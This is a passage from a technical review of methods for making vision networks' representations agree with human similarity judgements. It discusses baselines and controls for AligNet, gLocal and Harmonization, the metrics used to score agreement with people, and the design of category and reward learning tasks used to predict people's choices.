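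The last baseline uses the same fine-tuning with shuffled human labels, so that each triplet comes with an answer that a person gave to some other triplet. It shows the effect of the images, the loss and the penalties when the answers carry no information about the pictures, which can be large. For example, the fox, cat and starfish triplet in the description of gLocal had similarities of 2, 1 and 0, and its loss was 0.41, 1.41 or 2.41 depending on the answer. If all three answers are equally likely, the average loss is 1.41. If the network made all three similarities equal, the loss would be $\ln 3$, or 1.10, whatever the answer. Shuffled labels therefore train the network to treat all pairs as equally similar, and only the penalties counteract this.

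A shuffled control may be worse than the base model, so an aligned network could beat it without having improved at all. The distillation control will often be harder to beat, because its labels are informative even though no person supplied them. Shuffling is useful as an additional control, to check whether a gain depends on the answers.

A shuffled control would be most interesting for Harmonization. Giving each photograph the ClickMe map of another would remove any information about the particular object, but the maps would still share a focus on the middle of the picture. Fel and colleagues found that only 42 of their 84 networks matched people's maps of individual photographs better than the average of all the maps did. A network trained on shuffled maps could still learn to rely on the centre. Comparing it with a network trained on the correct maps would show whether it matters which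 parts of each particular object people clicked on. Neither the AligNet experiments nor the study by Demircan and colleagues included a shuffled control.

### How well matched were the networks in the learning tasks?

Demircan and colleagues used aligned models as their developers had released them. All three of their comparisons used a matched baseline, but none had a control with non-human labels. The questions this leaves open differ by method.

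Comparing an aligned network with an unaligned baseline leaves the fewest alternative explanations for gLocal, where the natural baseline is the same network without the transformation. Removing the human term from the gLocal objective gives the same baseline, because the remaining terms, the local loss and the penalty for departing from the identity matrix, are both smallest when every vector is unchanged. Any difference must then come from the triplets and people's answers to them. A competent network's answers to the same triplets might have worked as well as people's.

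DreamSim also starts from pretrained networks, but its fine-tuning adds generated pictures and a new loss as well as human choices. Demircan and colleagues found that DreamSim predicted people's choices less well after this fine-tuning. The human choices may have caused the decline, since they concern pose and layout more than broad categories, but the fine-tuning itself may also have caused it. If a control fine-tuned with non-human labels had declined even more, the human choices would have helped, but a comparison with the base model would not have shown this.

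Harmonization is the hardest method to judge because it happens during ImageNet training, so the harmonised network did not start from an earlier network that could serve as the baseline. The baseline has to come from a separate training run, and two runs on the same photographs can differ in length, learning rate, image cropping and distortion, and even software. Demircan and colleagues do not state whether their baselines shared a training recipe with the harmonised networks.

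There is some reason to worry that comparisons mix training recipes. For their survey of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues used weights supplied by each network's developers. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) describes a similar mixture, with six harmonised networks that the team trained itself in one software framework and other networks that came pretrained from a library for another. This is not direct evidence about the baselines in the learning tasks, but it shows how easily one comparison can combine two recipes. Fel and colleagues checked that two networks trained by their recipe without the human term matched the published accuracy. That is reassuring about ImageNet accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy there can still differ in how well they predict people.

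A difference in recipe might explain why task accuracy rose on average for the harmonised networks, or it might have hidden a real gain in choice prediction. Running the harmonised recipe again with the weight of the human term set to zero would remove this difference. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) comes close to this experiment, training six versions of one small network, ConvNeXt Tiny, with weights from 1 to 10. Human alignment scores stayed between 71.1% and 74.5% and did not rise steadily with the weight, while ImageNet accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 75.9%. The human term seems to have had its full effect at the lowest setting, so only a run at zero could show how large that effect was.

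### AligNet without the human judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues made their distillation control, UnAligNet, by skipping the step that fits the teacher to the THINGS answers and keeping the rest of the procedure.

The table gives the percentage agreement with people on THINGS triplets for every student that Muttenthaler and colleagues report. The last two columns split the total gain into the part the control also achieved and the part that appeared only with human judgements.

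| Student | Base model | Distillation control | AligNet | Gain without human judgements | Further gain with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S classifier | 39.28 | 49.97 | 59.44 | +10.69 | +9.47 |
| ViT-B classifier | 34.92 | 47.47 | 60.45 | +12.55 | +12.98 |
| ViT-L classifier | 34.84 | 49.30 | 60.75 | +14.46 | +11.45 |
| CapPa (writes captions) | 40.58 | 46.97 | 62.11 | +6.39 | +15.14 |
| DINO | 46.75 | 47.91 | 60.56 | +1.16 | +12.65 |
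| DINOv2 | 51.24 | 49.49 | 62.13 | −1.75 | +12.64 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20 | 46.44 | 62.54 | +3.24 | +16.10 |

About half of the ViT-B classifier's 25.5-point gain needed no human judgements. For DINOv2, the control did slightly worse than the base model, so the human judgements account for the whole gain and also made up for that small loss.

The choice of baseline changes which network seems to benefit most. ViT-L gained 25.9 points over its base model and DINOv2 gained 10.9, but their gains over the control were 11.5 and 12.6. Much of ViT-L's apparent advantage came from its base model scoring barely above guessing, which any competent teacher could have improved.

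The control is "without human judgements" only in that it leaves out the odd-one-out answers. SigLIP still learned from text that contains plenty of information about how people categorise things.

The control's gains also may not come from the teacher's representation of similarity. The unaligned teacher agrees with people on only 44.2% of THINGS triplets, and every control student did better, including five that scored lower than the teacher before training. The choice of training triplets may partly explain this, because each one spans two clusters and so trains the student to separate broad groups. When Muttenthaler and colleagues drew AligNet's triplets at random, the students were consistently and substantially worse at classifying from one example. Triplets built from ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those built from clusters.

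On THINGS, students overtook their teacher even without human judgements. This weakens an argument that Muttenthaler and colleagues make about one of the BREEDS benchmarks, where a network learns a category from some of its subgroups and has to recognise others. Some students did better than the teacher on that benchmark, which they take as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data mattered more there than the teacher. The distillation control's scores on BREEDS would be better evidence.

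On other sets of judgements, the human answers mattered more for broad categories than for fine distinctions. In one set, people rated how similar two pictures are. For pictures from different categories, the ViT-B classifier's correlation with these ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.42 in the control and to 0.70 with AligNet. Within single categories, such as animals or furniture, it rose from 0.23 to 0.42 in the control and to 0.45 with AligNet. For the smaller ViT-S, the control and AligNet were practically equal within categories (0.461 and 0.459). This is expected, given that the THINGS triplets were random.

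Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the human answers without distillation. A linear transformation fitted to the THINGS answers raised DINOv2 from 51.2% to 60.5%, nearly as high as the full method did. For the ViT-B classifier, the transformation alone added 10.6 points, the control (distillation without the human answers) added 12.6, and AligNet added 25.5, slightly more than the other two gains combined. So for this network, the human answers and distillation each account for roughly half of the gain, whichever is added first.

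Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINO and SigLIP directly on the human judgements in THINGS made them worse than the base models at one-shot ImageNet classification in almost every setting they tried. The judgements helped on this task only after the teacher had extended them to many more photographs. Because the gain depends on both the judgements and the teacher's extension of them, it would be misleading to assign a fixed share of it to the human data.

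The control did well on one-shot classification. AligNet beat it in 80 of 110 combinations of a model and a dataset, by a margin that Muttenthaler and colleagues call small but significant. They found that AligNet differed much less from the control than from the base models, and concluded that the improvements are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". Someone who saw only the comparison with the base models, where AligNet won 32 of 40 times, would reasonably have credited human judgements with most of the improvement. AligNet won a similar proportion of the time in both comparisons, so counting wins would not have revealed that its margin over the control was much smaller.

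Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared how the two procedures rearranged the ViT-B classifier's vectors. Both brought photographs from the same broad category closer together, relative to other pairs. But AligNet also drew together photographs of the same specific thing, while the control pushed them apart. In the pairs on which the two networks differed most, such as two pictures of a red panda, the control seemed to separate images by colour or style.

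To check this with people, they chose 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single category. AligNet gave half of the pairs much higher similarity scores than the control did, and the other half much lower ones. Forty-nine new participants then scored how similar the two pictures in each pair were in content. Each gave higher scores on average to the half that AligNet had scored as more similar. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's scores and at −0.12 with the control's, the latter not significantly different from zero.

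These correlations exaggerate how much the two networks differ in general. The networks differed most on these pairs, so anyone who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. Participants were also told to ignore superficial visual features, which counted against a network that had separated pictures by colour or style. Still, both networks had the same starting weights and the same kind of fine-tuning, so the human answers in THINGS are the most likely source of the difference. Those answers never compared two photographs of the same kind of object, yet they affected how the network arranged such photographs, and new participants agreed with the result.

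## Measuring how closely a network agrees with people

Most of the comparisons with AligNet's control used one score, the percentage of THINGS triplets on which a network and a person gave the same answer. Researchers also measure agreement using similarity ratings, choices between two pictures and maps of important pixels. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so whether a method has made a network more human-like depends partly on the measure used.

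### Odd-one-out accuracy and its ceiling

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which a network gives the same answer as a person. It can't distinguish a clear preference from a near tie, because the network's answer depends only on which of the three similarities is largest. For a fox, a cat and a starfish, if the network gives fox and cat a similarity of 2, and the other two pairs 1 and 0, its answer is the starfish. Its answer is still the starfish if the similarities are 2, 1.99 and 1.98, although a softmax would then give each animal a probability of about a third.

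Accuracy is also an average over many kinds of triplet, so two networks with the same accuracy may agree with people on different kinds. *Human alignment of neural network representations* sorted triplets by the concept that set the similar pair apart from the third image, and found that networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects badly.

No network can reach 100% on THINGS, because people disagree. If 60% of people would pick the starfish, 30% the fox and 10% the cat, the best possible answer matches a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best achievable score given this disagreement. On THINGS it is 66.7%, and random guessing scores 33.3%.

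Muttenthaler and colleagues report that their aligned teacher scored 61.7%. The share of the available range that it covers is

$$\frac{61.7 - 33.3}{66.7 - 33.3} = \frac{28.4}{33.4} \approx 0.85$$

Before alignment the same network scored 44.2%, which is about 33% of the range.

Rescaling matters most when comparing gains. On the rescaled measure, DINOv2 was still slightly closer to people than the ViT-L classifier after alignment. DINOv2 rose from 54% to 86% of the range, and ViT-L from 5% to 82%. Muttenthaler and colleagues report the students' improvements as relative increases, which range from 21% for DINOv2 to 74% for ViT-L and make it look as if ViT-L ended up far ahead.

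The ceiling also depends on which human answer counts as correct. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) scores models on THINGS against the most common human choice instead of individual answers. A network that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, so the 66.7% ceiling doesn't apply to these scores.

### Levels, and how a network can beat the human score

THINGS triplets mostly test broad categories. To test other distinctions as well, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements about ImageNet images. It contains answers from 473 people online, after exclusions, and uses three types of triplet. A coarse-grained triplet shows three different categories, a fine-grained one shows three images from the same category, and a class-boundary triplet shows two images from one category and one from another. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that random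 sampling would have overrepresented dogs, so the researchers first grouped its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those.

Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's. The table shows the range of scores for the seven student networks, next to a measure of how well people agree with one another.

| Triplet type | Human reliability | Base models | After AligNet |
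|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.9% | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine-grained | 65.9% | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class-boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% |

On coarse triplets, every AligNet model scored higher than the human reliability figure. The two numbers come from different tests, so they don't show that the networks agree with people more closely than people agree with each other.

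Suppose three of the five people pick the starfish, one picks the fox and one picks the cat. A network that picks the starfish scores 100%. To compute human reliability, Muttenthaler and colleagues hold out one person at a time and compare that person's answer with the most common answer among the other four. The three who picked the starfish match and the other two don't, so people score 60% on the same triplet.

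A simple calculation shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose that on every triplet 70% of people prefer one image and 15% prefer each of the others. With ties settled at random, human reliability would be about 62%, almost exactly the 61.9% found for coarse triplets. A network that always gave the most popular answer would match the majority of five people about 89% of the time. Real triplets vary in how much they divide people, so the true limit could be well below 89%. But a score of 68.6% may still leave a lot of room for improvement, even though it is higher than human reliability.

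Human reliability on Levels is roughly what a typical person would score, whereas the THINGS ceiling is a limit that no network should exceed except by luck. If the rescaling formula used 61.9% as the ceiling, the best AligNet model would cover 123% of the range.

The same network can also rank high on one type of triplet and low on the other two. Before alignment, the ViT-L classifier had the lowest score of the seven networks on coarse and fine triplets, but the highest on class-boundary triplets. This makes sense because it was trained to separate ImageNet's categories, and nothing in that training rewarded arranging them sensibly.

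An alignment method can also raise one score while lowering the others, so testing only one can be misleading. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted only a linear transformation to the smallest classifier, ViT-S, its score rose from 40.1% to 46.3% on coarse triplets. It fell from 51.3% to 43.4% on fine ones and from 92.2% to 85.3% at class boundaries.

Levels also includes response times, which help identify near ties that odd-one-out accuracy can't detect. People took longer over triplets on which they disagreed more, so a slow answer is a rough sign of a hard choice. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these times with the entropy of each network's three similarities, which is highest when all three are equal. On coarse triplets, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 for the base models and from 0.48 to 0.51 after AligNet. The aligned networks' similarities were closer to equal on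 many of the triplets that people found hard.

### Representational similarity analysis

In many datasets, people rated how similar pairs of images were or arranged images on a screen with similar ones close together. Researchers usually compare such data with a network's vectors by representational similarity analysis (RSA). They build one matrix of similarities from the human judgements and one from the vectors, then check whether the pairs rank in the same order of similarity in both.

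Suppose the items are a lizard, a horse, a fern and a chair, in that order. People rate each pair from 0 to 10, which gives the matrix $H$. The network's matrix $N$ contains the correlation between each pair of vectors.

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 7 & 4 & 0 \\ 7 & 10 & 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 3 & 10 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix} \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.3 & 0.5 \\ 0.8 & 0.3 & 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

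The diagonal only compares each image with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. That leaves six pairs to rank.

| Pair | People | Rank | Network | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard, horse | 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Lizard, fern | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, fern | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| Horse, chair | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Fern, chair | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
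| Lizard, chair | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With $n$ pairs and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.71$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If an alignment method swapped the network's value for lizard and horse with its value for lizard and fern, the sum would fall to 6 and the correlation would rise to 0.83.

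RSA can directly compare the similarity of lizard and horse with that of fern and chair. The odd-one-out task never does this, because any two pairs within a triplet share an image. But RSA uses only ranks, so the network in the example would still get 0.71 if all its similarities lay between 0.80 and 0.81 in the same order. Researchers also usually average many people's judgements before building the human matrix, which removes any record of how much those people disagreed.

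The correlation also depends on the choice of images. In a set that mixes categories, most pairs contain images from different categories, so the correlation mainly reflects broad distinctions. The psychologist Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected ratings for one mixed set and several single-category sets, such as animals or vegetables, and the same network can get quite different results on different sets.

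Ratios of correlations are even less informative than ratios of accuracies. On one set of arranged images, AligNet raised the ViT-B classifier's correlation from 0.046 to 0.660. That is a large gain, but it is a fourteenfold increase mostly because the classifier started so close to zero.

### Two-way forced choice on NIGHTS

On NIGHTS, a network's answer is whichever of the two options has a vector closer to the reference's. The score in this two-way forced choice is the share of triplets on which the network's answer matches the human one. Random guessing would score about 50%.

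The human answers in NIGHTS are unanimous, so the human ceiling should be close to 100%, which is unusual for this kind of task. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format with BAPPS, a set of distorted image patches on which the human ceiling is 83%. A score of 75% would cover half of the range between chance (50%) and the ceiling on NIGHTS, but about three quarters of it on BAPPS.

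As with triplets, the score doesn't depend on how much closer the chosen option is. Because the three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet share a subject, a network could also score very well without placing different animals, such as lizards and horses, near each other.

### Saliency maps and ClickMe

Fel and colleagues rank the pixels of each ClickMe photograph twice, by how often players clicked on them and by the network's saliency, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They average this over photographs and divide by 0.66, the correlation between the click maps of two random halves of the players.

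Unlike the Harmonization loss, the rank correlation uses all the pixels, so the order of unimportant background pixels affects the score too.

The network that agreed best with people, DenseNet121, reached only 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of the 84 networks on ImageNet, reached 22%.

Dividing by 0.66 means that a network scores 100% if it predicts the players as well as one half of them predicts the other. Both halves are noisy, but a network's saliency map has no noise from sampling players, so a perfect network could score more than 100%, much as on Levels. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares the behaviour of models and people, instead divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.66 for people and 1 for the network, the divisor would be 0.81 and DenseNet121 would score about 31% rather than 38%. The ranking of networks would stay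 the same, but the percentages depend on the divisor, and there is no single natural choice.

The score also doesn't measure whether the network classifies the image correctly. A network could rely on exactly the right part of the shovel and still classify it as a spoon.

### The scores disagree about which networks are human-like

Demircan and colleagues checked how four of these scores correlate, across networks, with choice prediction in their learning tasks. They measured choice prediction by McFadden's R², which reflects how much more probability a model assigns to people's choices than guessing would.

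| Score | Correlation with choice prediction | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 0.54 | Networks that an earlier study had also tested |
| The same, after probing | 0.61 | The same networks |
| Peterson's similarity ratings | 0.35 | Animals, fruit and vegetables only |
| NIGHTS | None | All the vision models |
| ClickMe | −0.48 | Supervised ImageNet classifiers only |

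(Probing here means fitting a linear transformation to the odd-one-out answers before scoring the network.)

Demircan and colleagues expected a strong relationship between networks' scores on THINGS and how well they predicted people's choices in the learning tasks, because the tasks used THINGS images and hidden rules built from the embedding derived from the odd-one-out answers. The correlation was only moderate, at 0.54. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then whichever of two networks scores higher on THINGS would also predict choices better a little over two thirds of the time.

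The correlation with Peterson's ratings is weaker, but this should not be attributed only to the change of images and participants. Demircan and colleagues had only the ratings for three single categories. Their learning tasks depended on whether something was metallic, a food or an animal, which has little to do with how similar two vegetables are. Ratings for the mixed set might well have correlated more strongly.

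A missing correlation with NIGHTS would also be unsurprising if networks hardly differ in how well they agree with people on fine distinctions, because scores that are close together can't predict much. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found uniformly high agreement at this level across models.

Networks that agreed more with ClickMe tended to predict people's choices less well. Demircan and colleagues needed the gradient of an ImageNet class to compute the ClickMe score, so they could compute it only for supervised models with ImageNet outputs. This excludes the CLIP models, which predicted people's choices best. They suggest that agreeing with people about pixels might conflict with agreeing about meaning. The size and accuracy of the networks could also explain the correlation. Fel and colleagues found that the more accurate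 networks after DenseNet121 agreed less with ClickMe, and in the learning tasks larger networks tended to predict choices better. If the newer networks in the sample were both larger and more accurate, the two scores would move in opposite directions even if neither affected the other. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training on ClickMe would make a network worse at predicting choices.

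Scores also disagree outside these learning tasks. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 69 measures of agreement with people or other primates, some based on behaviour and some on brain recordings. Across the 80 models that had every score, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, odd-one-out accuracy correlated more with measures of agreement with V1, the first visual area of the cortex, than with other behavioural measures. Agreement on ClickMe did not correlate significantly with any other measure, but this is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because Ahlert and colleagues corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. With 42 models, a correlation had to be about 0.5 in size to count as significant, so the −0.48 from the learning tasks would not have counted either.

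Averaging the measures doesn't really solve the problem. Brain-Score, the benchmark that supplied most of the data, averages a behavioural and a neural score. The two models with the highest averages ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the old one.

Scores tend to agree when they use the same human data. Ahlert and colleagues found strong correlations among behavioural measures, especially those from a single dataset. In *Pixels over Symbols*, a model's consistency with human responses correlated at 0.94 with its error consistency, but at only 0.48 with its accuracy. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) used five formulas to compare four models' attention maps with maps of where people looked. On average, switching from one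 formula to another reversed the order of fewer than one of the six pairs of models. The human task seems to matter much more than the formula, although four models are very few.

Colin and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in the learning tasks when they studied how easily people can interpret a network's features. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature and then had to point to it in a new image or describe it in words. Across six networks, agreement with people on THINGS correlated at 0.84 with how well participants could point to the features. Coarse triplets from Levels gave a correlation of 0.71, which was in the same direction but not significant. The correlations for NIGHTS (−0.41) and for overlap with the image regions that people use (0.14) were not significant either. With six networks, one unusual network could change any of these figures.

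Scores that rank a mixed collection of networks differently may still respond in similar ways to a single change in training. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a network with the same architecture and data, varying only how much the training rewarded correct labels and how much it rewarded modelling the images themselves. On six benchmarks, including BAPPS and ClickMe, agreement with people was never highest at either extreme. This alone is weak evidence, since six peaks placed at random among 11 settings would all miss the two ends about 30% of the time. But the best settings also tended to cluster near the middle, which is harder to explain by chance. A correlation across networks therefore can't show whether an alignment method that raises one score will raise another. To find out, researchers have to measure both scores before and after applying the method.

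## Setting up learning tasks that people and networks both perform

Similarity ratings, odd-one-out answers and click maps record how people judge images in front of them. In a learning task, people also have to work out which of an object's properties matters, then apply what they learned to new objects. Demircan and colleagues built two such tasks from THINGS photographs, and a procedure for testing how well any network's vectors predict people's choices. Their code and the anonymised choices are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis or add networks to it.

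### Two games with a hidden rule

In the category learning task, participants delivered gifts to two dinosaurs, Julty and Folty. On each trial, they saw a photograph of one object and pressed a key to send the object to Julty or Folty. They knew from the instructions that the two never liked the same gifts, but not what either liked. In the reward learning task, participants saw two photographs on each trial and tried to pick the one worth more.

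The hidden rules came from the 49-dimension embedding that Hebart and colleagues had derived from odd-one-out answers. Each participant was randomly given one of three dimensions, which describe how metallic, food-related or animal-related an object is. These three account for the most variance in the embedding, according to an early version of the study, *Language Aligned Visual Representations Predict Human Behavior in Naturalistic Learning Tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023).

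Every participant saw a different sample of 120 photographs. Most objects score close to zero on any one dimension, so a purely random sample would contain few clearly metallic objects. The researchers therefore divided the scores into five equally sized bins, sampled objects evenly from the bins and picked a photograph of each object at random.

For category learning, they split each participant's sample at its median score. In the metallic condition, the more metallic half belonged to Julty and the rest to Folty, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. For reward learning, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. If the scores in a sample ran from 0 to 2, an object with a score of 0.5 would be worth 25.

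| | Category learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 98 | 99 |
| People analysed | 91 | 82 |
| Trials per person | 120 | 60 |
| Photographs per trial | 1 | 2 |
| Choices analysed | 10,920 | 4,920 |
| Feedback | "Correct" or "wrong", for 2 seconds | Rewards of both photographs, for 1.5 seconds |
| Median time | 12 min 38 s | 9 min 26 s |
| Payment | £1.50, plus a bonus of up to £6.00 | £2.00, plus a bonus of up to £4.00 |

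Participants worked online, with no time limit on their choices, and had to answer questions about the instructions before they could start. No photograph appeared twice, so remembering that the kettle went to Julty helped only if they could work out what this implied for other objects, such as a saucepan.

The feedback gave participants the same information whichever option they chose. With only two dinosaurs to choose from, "wrong" revealed the right answer, and in reward learning both rewards appeared on the screen. Demircan, Pettini and colleagues (2022) used this kind of feedback in a forerunner of the reward task, described in *Decision-Making with Naturalistic Options*, and noted that it removes any need to explore. It also makes modelling easier, because a model can learn from the same information as the participant.

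### One trial through the model

Suppose a participant in the metallic condition has reached trial 31 and sees a kettle. To predict her choice using a given network, the researchers first extract the network's vectors for the kettle and the 30 earlier photographs. They use the last layer before the classification step, or the final layer if the network has no such step. They keep the network's weights frozen throughout.

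A simple model, the learner, then trains on the 30 earlier vectors and the correct dinosaur for each. It never sees the participant's own choices. For category learning, the learner is a logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its weighted total for a vector $x$ into a probability:

$$p = \Pr(\text{Julty}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top x}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

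where $t$ is the current trial, $p_i$ is the learner's probability for photograph $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that photograph belonged to Julty and 0 if it belonged to Folty. (The conference version of the paper prints this formula with a slip, as something to maximise.) The last term is needed because 30 photographs can't settle the values of several hundred weights. Many different boundaries would separate the two groups perfectly, and the penalty favours one with small weights.

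Suppose the kettle's vector had only two numbers, $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the learned weights were $(2, -0.5)$. The total would be $1.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$, which gives Julty a probability of 0.80. On trial 32, the learner adds the kettle and its correct dinosaur to the training data and learns the weights again from scratch.

The learner has nothing to compare until both dinosaurs have received a gift, so in the 2023 version, Demircan and colleagues added one uninformative made-up example for each category.

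Reward learning needs a learner that predicts amounts, so the researchers used Bayesian linear regression. It starts from the assumption that all weights are probably close to zero and revises this as rewards come in. Its best estimate of the weights is

$$w = \beta \left( \lambda I + \beta X^\top X \right)^{-1} X^\top r$$

where the rows of $X$ are the vectors seen so far, $r$ holds their rewards, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner expects small weights, and $\beta$ is larger when the rewards seem less noisy. The software sets both constants by how well they account for the rewards.

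For example, suppose each image's vector is a single number, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. One trial shows an image with the value 1, worth 20 more than average, and an image with the value −1, worth 20 less. The weight is then $40 / (1 + 2) = 13.3$, although a weight of 20 would fit both rewards exactly. After ten such trials, the weight is $400 / 21 = 19.0$. The learner's predictions therefore start closer to the average and approach the observed rewards as examples accumulate.

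### From the learner's estimate to a person's choice

A probability of 0.80 for Julty is the learner's estimate of the right answer. People differ in how closely they follow such estimates, so a further step converts them into predicted choices. It uses a mixed-effects logistic regression, which fits one slope for the whole group and an adjustment for each participant:

$$\Pr(\text{participant } i \text{ chooses Julty}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + u_i) z}}$$

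Here $z$ is the learner's estimate minus the average estimate, divided by the standard deviation, $b$ is the group's slope and $u_i$ is the participant's adjustment. In reward learning, $z$ is calculated from the difference between the predicted rewards of the two images.

If the estimates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the kettle's 0.80 becomes a $z$ of 1.2. Suppose $b$ is 1. A participant with an adjustment of 0.5 has a slope of 1.5, so the predicted chance that she chooses Julty is 85.8%. For a participant with an adjustment of −0.7, the slope is 0.3 and the chance is 58.9%. A participant who guesses throughout should have a slope near zero, so every prediction stays near 50%. The regression has no intercept, so it can't represent a habit of favouring one dinosaur or the image on the right.

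The researchers leave out each choice in turn, fit the regression to the remaining choices and record the probability that the regression gives to what the person did. The remaining choices include others by the same person, even later ones, so this doesn't test how well the model would predict a new person's choices.

Human choices affect only the slopes, while the learner's hundreds of weights depend only on the correct answers. This protects against one kind of overfitting, because a network with longer vectors can't score better simply by having more parameters to fit to people's choices.

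### McFadden's R²

The negative log likelihood measures how badly a model predicts a set of choices. It adds up $-\ln p$ over all choices, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the option the person took. If the first participant sends the kettle to Julty, that trial adds 0.15. If she sends it to Folty, it adds 1.95. Under a random model, which assigns 50% to each option, the trial adds 0.69 either way.

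McFadden's R² compares this total with the random model's:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

For 120 choices between two options, the random model's total is $120 \ln 2 = 83.2$. A model with a total of 58.2 scores $1 - 58.2/83.2 = 0.30$. Random guessing scores 0, a model that correctly predicts every choice with certainty would score 1, and a model that is often confident and wrong can score below 0.

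A score of 0.30 means that the model gave the person's choices a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A score of 0.10 corresponds to about 54%. The score is not the percentage of choices that the model predicts.

Models can't score near 1 because people make some mistakes that nobody could predict. If a participant is right 80% of the time and her mistakes are random, a model that knew the rule and her error rate would give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every trial and score 0.28. If she were right 70% of the time, it would score 0.12. To do better, a model has to predict which objects will mislead a participant, such as a gilded picture frame that she mistakes for metal. A noise ceiling is hard to estimate for these tasks because no participant sees a photograph twice and each sees a different sample.

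Two models can also have similar R² values even when one consistently beats the other. In the 2022 study, Demircan and colleagues had 25 people make 150 choices each and compared a linear learner with a Gaussian process, which predicts an image's reward from the rewards of similar images. The models' R² values were 0.2792 and 0.2786, respectively. But when the researchers compared the models person by person, they estimated that the linear learner best described 87% of people and the Gaussian process 11%.

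In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) reused the two later tasks and returned to person-by-person comparisons. They replaced the mixed-effects regression with a separate temperature for each participant, which serves the same purpose as a personal slope but without a shared group slope.

### Choice prediction and task accuracy

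Task accuracy is the share of trials on which the learner favours the right dinosaur or the more valuable image, and it can be calculated without participants' choices. Learners with higher task accuracy usually predict those choices better, because most participants learn the rule and answer correctly more often than not. The two measures had a correlation of 0.73 across the networks that Demircan and colleagues tested. They also show trials from the second half of the reward task on which a participant and all the CLIP models preferred the less valuable image, while a learner trained on the embedding itself chose correctly. On one of these trials, the two images were worth 71 and 76. Such trials lower CLIP's task accuracy but improve its choice prediction.

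### What the design choices cost

The researchers excluded everyone who scored below 50%, which removed 7 people from category learning and 17 from reward learning. Someone who guesses throughout has only about a 45% chance of scoring that low, so most people who guess throughout would remain. If all 17 people excluded from reward learning were guessing, about 20 of the 82 who remained probably were too. Their choices would pull every network's R² towards zero and make differences between networks harder to see.

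The cut-off also removes some people who firmly followed a wrong rule, such as sorting the gifts by size. The procedure couldn't have predicted them well anyway, because its learner trains on the correct answers. It can imitate the mistakes of a person who uses the right rule but misjudges certain objects, but not those of a person who uses a wrong rule.

For each participant, the researchers chose the penalty $\alpha$ that gave the learner the best task performance. Choosing the penalty that best matched the participant's choices would have tuned the learner to human data. As a result, the learner may learn the task better than the participant. It retains every earlier photograph perfectly and weights them all equally. It also benefits slightly from hindsight, because the penalty was chosen for the whole session.

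The mixed-effects step can only partly correct for this, because each person's slope is the same across all trials. Suppose the learner is confident by trial 10 but the participant works out the rule at trial 40. A steep slope predicts her later choices well and her early ones badly, and a shallow slope does the reverse. A network whose vectors make the rule easier to learn could therefore gain task accuracy without predicting people any better.

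Part of the evidence for using linear learners comes from the 2022 study. When the learners worked from the embedding's 49 scores, the linear learner and the Gaussian process did far better than two simpler strategies. One of these used only the most successful score so far and reached an R² of 0.03, and the other weighted all scores equally and reached 0.005. With vectors from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the linear learner reached an R² of 0.17 and the other three stayed below 0.01. This supports using a linear learner with network vectors, although the result comes from one small network and 25 people.

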